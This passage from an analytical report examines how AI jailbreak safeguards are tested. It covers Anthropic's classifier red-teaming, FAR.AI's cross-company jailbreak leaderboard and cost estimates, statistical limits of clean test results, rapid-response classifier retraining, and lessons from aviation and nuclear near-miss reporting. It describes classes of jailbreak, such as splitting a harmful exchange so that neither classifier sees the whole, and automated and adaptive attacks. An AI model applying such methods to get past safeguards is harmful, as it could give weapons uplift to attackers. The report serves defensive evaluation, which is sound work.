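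The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial at the other extreme. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, tested whether the model gave novices more help with planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an existing model. This is a sensible comparison for a company deciding what its own release would add. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, and one participant's score was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but a small trial cannot support that conclusion, since even the trial with 153 people could not rule out a doubling.

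### How a safeguard test works

Testing safeguards is more like a contest than an experiment. Among the best documented tests are Anthropic's of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content.

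The first step is to choose an attacker and a goal. Anthropic invited outside red-teamers and gave them access to a guarded model, but not to its inner workings. In its recent tests, it gave them eight weapons-related questions and asked for a single jailbreaking approach that would work on all of them. Someone building a weapon needs help with many steps, so an approach that works on only one question is much less useful than one that works on all eight.

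Anthropic paid testers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round, and paid more for approaches that answered more questions. Testers tend to look for whatever pays, so in later rounds Anthropic cut the rewards for narrow jailbreaks and added bonuses for detailed answers. Some people appeared to be using the programme for free access to a model, so Anthropic counted only requests from users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. Without that rule, ordinary conversations would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

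Grading is hard because a model can seem to comply while giving an answer too vague to help anyone. Anthropic first had a model without safeguards answer each question, then turned the important points of its answers into a marking scheme. Other AI models then graded the testers' results. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of the answer from the model without safeguards. Anthropic called an approach a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

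Finally, the testers report what they found, the developer changes the defence, and testers attack again. The new round is necessary because a fix may stop the reported attack but not similar attacks, or may create a new weakness.

### Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trials of Anthropic's classifiers. In a private test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, which in that test meant one approach that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A later version refused 0.38% of real requests and added about 23% to the cost of running the model. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack its classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly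 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

These systems used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer. Later testers found attacks that worked because neither classifier saw the whole exchange, and the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. When Anthropic tried two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions, disguising the exchange also lowered the model's accuracy, from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced accuracy less.

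In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in three stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. This closed much of the gap but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The small classifier can be wrong often because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final version, a probe that reads the model's internal signals does the first check with almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide.

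| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
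| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no approach that got it to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Running the system takes about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and about one twenty-ninth as much as the researchers' own version of the older design. It refuses one request in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for the 2025 system.

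The savings are clearer than the gain in security. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same small chance of success, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave testers practice questions with marking schemes before the last two rounds. Those changes probably made the later tests tougher, so the improvement may be larger than the table shows, but it is hard to say by how much.

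The reward programme found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The researchers also learned that ordinary software bugs can work as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier is useless if a configuration error stops it from seeing the conversation. Such bugs are a good reason to test the whole product, but Sinha and colleagues found that AI red teams rarely do.

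### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. This is strong evidence that developers can make jailbreaking much harder in a short time. But seven hours is still less than one working day, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

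Hours of expert work are an easy measure to understand, but they depend on the tester and on luck. One tester took 100 hours to find the only fully universal jailbreak of Anthropic's single exchange classifier. Testers took an average of 33 hours to find a high-risk vulnerability in the next system, although they found such vulnerabilities at almost the same rate in both systems.

Automation makes the measure even less stable. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, most of them at the institute, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. An expert may need weeks to build such a tool but very little time to reuse it, so the effort measured for the first success can greatly overstate the effort needed for later ones. Automated searches can be detected, however,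 because they send many requests and the safeguards block a large share of them. Account bans and monitoring across conversations can therefore stop attacks that a test of the classifiers alone would count as successes.

### Comparing developers

Anthropic's tests cannot be used to compare its safeguards with those of other companies, because each company sets its own questions, rewards and definition of success. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, therefore put models from four companies through the same test in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

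The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks, which they call variants. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested the variants on 360 harmful requests in five areas, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

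Trying every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tried each variant on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than four. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 new requests, and tested those that worked on at least half of them on the full 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
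|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | no success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | no success |

More than three quarters of the expert's variants worked against Grok 4.5. Random variants succeeded in much the same areas, and the expert mainly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. A developer could therefore find most of these weaknesses before releasing a model with a random search that needs few resources.

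Newer models were not always safer. Expert variants produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A company that retested only the biology safeguards would have missed the lack of improvement in the other areas.

The gap between the companies is too large for grading errors to explain, though such errors do affect the exact counts. AI models graded the answers, and the researchers checked 600 of the grades by hand. The AI graders wrongly marked 2.3% of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that average miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The two vulnerable models may therefore have more universal jailbreaks than the table shows. The miss rate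 for the strongest models is unknown, because the checkers found no successful jailbreaks in the sample from earlier Claude and GPT models. The graders judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so the comparison measures the strength of safeguards and not uplift.

#### What a jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would have to spend. In simple form, their formula is:

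cost ≈ price of one attempt × number of variants tried before one works × attempts per variant

The price of one attempt depends on what the company charges for the model. The number of variants depends on how common working jailbreaks are and how much they differ, because ten versions of the same trick give an attacker fewer options than ten unrelated ones. The number of attempts per variant depends on how carefully the attacker checks a jailbreak's reliability. FAR.AI assumes a sensible attacker tries each variant eight times and runs the full 103 attempts only on those that look promising.

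Suppose that an attempt costs 10 cents, that one variant in 50 works, and that 10% of variants pass the first check. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant:

$0.10 × 50 × 17.5 = $87.50

An attacker who skipped the first check and ran all 103 attempts on every variant would spend $515. FAR.AI's own estimates show a similar saving. For Grok 4.5, the typical cost in a single area was $164 with the first check and $925 without it.

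Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they give a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost of finding one in each area, more than 100 times the cheapest result for Grok 4.5. The same limit applies to every area without a success, including the biology safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random search. It reflects the size of the test and is weak evidence of how strong any particular safeguard is. All the estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the companies is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same when the researchers changed their assumptions.

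### What a clean result proves

A test with no successes sets a limit on how often attacks succeed, but the limit is higher than many readers would guess. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

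(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The test cannot reliably distinguish a true rate of zero from one in 500 or one in 1,000. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 1,000 attempts would record no successes 37% of the time, and an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

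FAR.AI's random search comes close to meeting these conditions, because the researchers drew the variants at random. Leaving grading errors aside, the clean result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that fewer than 0.3% of such variants are universal jailbreaks. But the building blocks can form more than 100 million variants, so at 0.3%, more than 300,000 of them would be universal jailbreaks. The 0.3% bound does not cover the expert's 500 variants, because the expert chose them deliberately.

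Most red-teaming is further from the ideal, because testers usually try each idea many times with small changes, and if the idea is bad, all of those attempts fail. A thousand attempts that consist of 20 ideas with 50 versions each may provide little more evidence than 20 independent attempts, which would put the upper bound near 14%. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to calculate a bound by treating the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system as independent.

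An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption, because each failure helps the attacker choose the next attempt. A four-digit combination lock, for example, has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance with each guess, and 1,000 random guesses will probably all fail. By the rule of three, a tester who saw those failures would correctly report a success rate below 0.3% per guess. But if the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief who listens can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 40 guesses. The tester's figure is nearly useless for predicting what this thief would do, because it applies only to random guessing.

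A safeguard can also give information away, because an attacker usually learns whether it blocked a request. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its comparison because they would have cost too much to run on so many requests. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They therefore present their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it is clearly behind the best available practice, but one that passes may still be insecure. More random attempts would tighten the bound without bringing it closer to an adaptive attacker's chance of success. To learn about that chance, a developer has to let skilled people and programs adapt their attacks to the safeguards, and report how much time, money and access they had.

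### How instructions shape what red teams find

Even skilled testers look mainly where their instructions direct them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 respects, including their length and how precisely they defined harm. They ranged from little more than a request to make the AI behave badly to detailed categories of harm.

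To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker then used each set to make 100 attacks on each of five models. Of these 22,500 attacks, about 20,800 gave usable results. The attacker, its method and the grading stayed the same throughout.

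Averaged across subjects, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. The effect of added detail varied by subject. For physical harm, more detail led to fewer successes. One well-guarded model gave harmful answers to 13.9% of attacks based on the broad instructions and 5.3% of those based on the most specific ones, probably because naming a notorious danger triggered its refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

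Success rates varied more with other features of the text. The rate was 21.7% for instructions with worked examples and 14.4% for those without. It was 15.1% for instructions that defined harm and 18.7% for those that did not, perhaps because the definitions made the attacker more cautious. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones. This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared five source texts that also differed in other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions experimentally. The style of a single text could therefore account for much of the difference.

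The choice of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the choice of model to attack, at about 1.31. Two companies could therefore report different attack success rates for equally strong models because they had told their testers to look for different harms. The study involved no human testers, who might ignore parts of the instructions or follow their own curiosity, so the size of the effect with people is unknown. Feffer and colleagues recommend that red teams publish their instructions with their results, or describe them if the full text could help an attacker.

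## From one observed attack to a lasting fix

When a red team or an investigator finds a jailbreak, the developer often has only one example of it. The quickest response is to block that exact prompt, but an attacker can get around this by changing a few words. To stop the whole class of attack, a classifier has to learn what the versions that work have in common, and still let through harmless requests that look similar.

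### The Rapid Response method

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a classifier can learn a class of attack from a single example. Attackers had broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of their release. The researchers therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly, instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. Their most successful version of the method has six steps:

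1. Observe one successful jailbreak.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 variants that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests.
3. Add an equal number of harmless requests from real conversations.
4. Retrain the classifier that screens users' requests on this mixture.
5. Set the score above which the classifier blocks a request, so that the system refuses about as many requests as it did before.
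6. Retest the system with new attacks.

The fifth step matters because a classifier can stop every attack by blocking everything. If the refusal rate stays the same, any improvement has to come from better telling attacks apart from harmless requests.

The researchers tried six published attack strategies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. These are relative reductions, so an attack that used to work half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in its altered form.

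Most of the generalisation came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier only on many copies of the observed examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The researchers also tried a method that generated text-matching rules for each attack, which worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones.

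The test was easier than real use in two ways. The harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably helped keep refusals low. The researchers also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way past it. They warn that attackers who know how the method works may be able to exploit it.

The method also assumes that someone can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if the check is too slow or expensive to run while the model is answering. In the experiment, another AI model checked whether attacks had succeeded, and the researchers treated its judgements as correct. Real cases, such as the Chinese dating apps, can be harder to recognise, and a classifier cannot be trained on successful attacks that nobody has noticed.

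### What later systems have shown

One way to notice new attacks is to look for requests that are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that a version of Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they disguised the requests in three unfamiliar ways. Their own system flags unfamiliar requests and retrains on them. It typically needed only two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

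Some harmful requests look ordinary, however. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past the classifier of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Two were kinds of misinformation written in normal language. AdaptiveGuard detected nothing unusual in these two, so it never adapted to them.

Sangfor's own system, in use since April 2026, is close to a commercial version of Rapid Response. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new topic, such as help with illegal gambling, the harmless examples cover the same topic, so the classifier can't just learn to block any mention of it. The system keeps the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier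 ones. It then trains a new classifier on these and on the examples from all earlier rounds, so that what was learned in those rounds isn't lost.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. In the first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. A new classifier counted as a success only if it scored high on a test that penalised both missed attacks and false alarms. The system failed twice on an attack in a less common language, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language. These results are good evidence that developers can repair a classifier quickly in real use, but they do not show that the attackers gave up. The system examines only single exchanges, not whole conversations.

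### How much harm happens before a fix

The value of a quick repair depends on how much harm comes before it. A simple model is:

harmful successes before a fix = attempts per day × success rate × days to detect and repair

Suppose that people use a new jailbreak 200 times a day and succeed 5% of the time. The developer takes seven days to notice and three days to repair the classifier:

200 × 0.05 × 10 = 100 harmful successes

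If the developer cuts the repair time from three days to one, the total falls only to 80. If it also cuts the detection time from seven days to one, the total falls to 20. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, which may be the larger part of the delay.

The model depends on two unlikely assumptions, that the fix works completely and that the number of attempts stays the same. A fix that reduces successes by 93.6% would still leave 0.64 successful attacks a day in this example, or about 19 a month. If the jailbreak spreads, a delay allows many more successful attacks. If there were 10 on the first day and the daily number doubled, the total would be 310 after five days and 10,230 after ten.

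### When one success could be catastrophic

Adding up successful attacks makes sense for scam emails, because each one does limited harm and the developer can prevent most of them by acting quickly. It makes much less sense for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because a fix after the first success would come too late.

Suppose a faster response reduces the expected number of successes by 99%, from 100 to one. If successes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is still 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the expected number to about 0.01. That requires strong safeguards before the first attack, such as the Constitutional Classifiers, or not offering the capability at all. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate on its own when a single answer can cause substantial harm.

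They see more promise where an attacker needs help over a long period, because the developer has more chances to step in. Attackers may also try out a jailbreak on minor requests first, and the developer may learn of it through a reward programme before anyone uses it for harm. But the rocket developers in Yemen also needed many sessions, and Anthropic's ban came too late to take away what they had built. Waiting for a pattern to form can also be dangerous. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content alerts staff only after it finds at least 30 similar conversations. That threshold is a sensible way to avoid false alarms about gambling, but an alert about biological weapons could come far too late.

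### When attackers adapt

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against automated attackers that revise their prompts after each response. One attacker succeeded 50% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, when the model had no added defence. The best existing defence reduced this only to 35.2%. A stronger attacker succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and 79.7% against the best existing one.

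The researchers then let the defence learn as well. After each task, a judge model reviews what happened. If it finds harm, the system writes a general rule about what to look for and how to respond, and adds the rule to the model's instructions when a similar request arrives. This reduced the two attackers' success rates to 7.8% and 17.8%. The advantage was much smaller on Kimi K3, which was harder to attack in the first place: 10.5% and 10.4% of attacks succeeded against the learning defence, compared with 13.9% and 12.2% against the best alternatives. The attackers had a limited number of tries, so they might do better with more.

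This approach still depends on recognising harm afterwards, and the experiments used the same AI model as both judge and defender. A model that fails to recognise a request as harmful may make the same mistake when it reviews its own answer.

A defence that learns also gives attackers something new to manipulate. They might feed it misleading examples so that it starts blocking legitimate users. This is one reason Sangfor still has a person confirm each threat. Learning defences are also not yet the norm. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes another, describes current defences as largely static.

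Because attackers adapt, a developer also has to add up the exposure from every new method. Suppose attackers find 15 methods in two months, as many new threats as Sangfor faced, and each produces 10 successful attacks a day for two days before the developer blocks it. The total is 300 successful attacks, even though every repair was quick. A fix that covers a broad class of attack can reduce this total by making new methods harder to find, which a faster but narrower fix would not do.

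### Project Glasswing and the wait for repairs

Repairs can take much longer when the weakness is in other people's software. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find software flaws before attackers could do so with similar AI models. The company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release at the time. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which are maintained by volunteers.

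Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, progress depended less on finding flaws than on how quickly people could check, report and repair those the model had found. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The security firm VulnCheck published a critical review in November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. Both figures come from a longer series of counts that Anthropic (2026) publishes on a dashboard and defines in *About this dashboard* (2026).

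| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Possible flaws found by Claude, before any check |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, including 3,225 that came directly from Anthropic and may contain false alarms |
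| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | The part of the patched group that the ledger lists as fixed |

The 4,866 reports are therefore not all real, unrepaired flaws. Anthropic sent many of them without an outside check, and about 400 already had a fix that the ledger did not yet show. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that VulnCheck makes the repair rate look worse by using the lower number. The choice of number also affects the trend. VulnCheck found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208 to 629, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

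Even on Anthropic's figures, reports of flaws are arriving much faster than patches. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to a copy of the text at Openwall (2026), a computer security site. Over the next 164 days, the totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day, so the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

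In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, some had probably released fixes without announcing them, and the project was adding work for people already overloaded. The first reason is now weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may have been duplicates or mistakes, but overload now looks like the more important explanation.

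#### How good the reports are

Maintainers lose time on every report that turns out to be wrong or trivial. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but the outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. The figure also counts flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers may decide not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 reports from Anthropic that he had assessed or published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Claude also tends to overstate the danger. Garrity found in September that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

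Other maintainers are more positive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued reports that came with a working demonstration, because an engineer can verify them right away. A report's value may therefore depend on the project and on how much the sender has already checked.

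Anthropic responded to the shortage of human reviewers by launching a free scanner in October that sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. This gets warnings out sooner, which matters because Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. But it also leaves the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it. Anthropic advises projects to join only if they can already keep up with verified reports, and it sets no 90-day deadline for unchecked ones. In August, it also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

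#### Repairs outside the ledger

The public counts leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using another Claude model. It attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own code. The slow pace of open-source repairs is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a well-staffed company can fix flaws.

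VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 that it traced to Anthropic. The low number is a reason to be careful with the most dramatic claims about Glasswing, but it is weak evidence about the project's value, because the project is meant to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells tools for finding them, so both have a commercial interest in the argument.

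#### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anthropic has since argued that fixing flaws one at a time will never be enough. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how the company used Claude to search 25 large projects for code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders. Closing off such code protects against all the flaws in it, including undiscovered ones. In OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, Claude found that people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature, even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers responded with a version that puts about 20% of the code out of reach until a user logs in.

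## Learning from near misses in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Project Glasswing produced warnings faster than people could act on them. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have had the same problem for decades, because they collect reports of events that did little or no harm. They do this because disasters are too rare to teach them enough.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Warns of Rising Risk in Mixed-Use Airspace Near Busy Airports* (2026) counts 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025. If a new safety measure cut the underlying rate by a fifth, from 12 a year to 9.6, researchers could not detect the improvement from one year's figures, because chance alone moves the yearly count up or down by three or four. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test, they would need about 30 years of data from before the change and 30 from after it, with nothing else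 changing in the meantime. Near misses supply evidence much faster, since aviation workers in the United States now file about 10,000 reports of mistakes and hazards every month.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots, but that the industry had no system for warning those at other airlines.

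The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots have good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Anyone may report, including controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, but airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than half of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026.

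The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone for breaking aviation rules. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
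- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The protection covers only honest mistakes. NASA leaves the names in when it passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

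Two analysts read each ordinary report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, sometimes phone the person who reported it, then remove identifying details and destroy the original. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that could fix it, though NASA cannot order it to do so. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the example of confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles airport. After an alert, the airport said it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

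By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. The alerts are few enough for an airport or manufacturer to read. Many of the reports that don't lead to alerts contribute to a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter.

### Does the reporting system make flying safer?

NASA credits ASRS with a part in several major changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and speak up about problems, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. These are plausible successes, but other improvements came at the same time. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody can know what would have happened in those decades without ASRS,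 and NASA accepts that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more danger or just more willingness to report it. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed a surge in 2023 as a sign that people were willing to speak up. Much of this surge, however, was a recovery from the pandemic. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, 62% more than in 2020 but slightly fewer than in 2019. NASA also does not verify what people report. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter and business aviation, says its own similar reports show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet be used to measure how much it has changed.

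Two recent disasters show that reporting can work while the rest of the process fails. In March 2026, an airliner hit a fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia airport in New York, killing two pilots. In *‘Please do something’*, Ellis and Hicken (2026) found at least a dozen ASRS reports of hazards at LaGuardia from the previous two years. One described controllers clearing a plane to cross a runway while another plane was landing. The reports described the same kind of danger, though perhaps not the exact failure that caused the crash.

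The evidence is stronger for the January 2025 collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people. According to FlightGlobal, investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. The data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. Gizmodo reports that 85 of the events were serious and that officials had reviewed such near-collisions case by case. That approach made it easy to miss that the helicopter route itself was the problem.

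Local air traffic control staff had noticed the danger, but the FAA failed to act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). About six weeks after the crash, the FAA removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts, which it could have decided to do earlier. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that safety gaps remained in November, including an unresolved conflict over the route's altitude requirements.

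### How nuclear analysts measure a near miss

Nuclear power had a warning like the one before the TWA crash. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged it to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after the same kind of valve failure. Part of the reactor core melted.

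The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979 (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). A precursor is an event or fault that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. Analysts take what failed as given, then calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

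They do this with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a defence could work or fail. The example below uses invented numbers and a much simpler plant than any real one. The plant loses its connection to the electricity grid, and the reactor shuts down but still needs cooling. Either of two diesel generators can power the cooling pumps, and each has a 2% chance of failing. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can take over, with a 5% chance of failing. If everything was in working order beforehand, the chance of core damage is:

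0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

Suppose generator A failed, generator B started, and the plant suffered no damage. The analyst sets A's chance of failure to 100% and works through the remaining branches.

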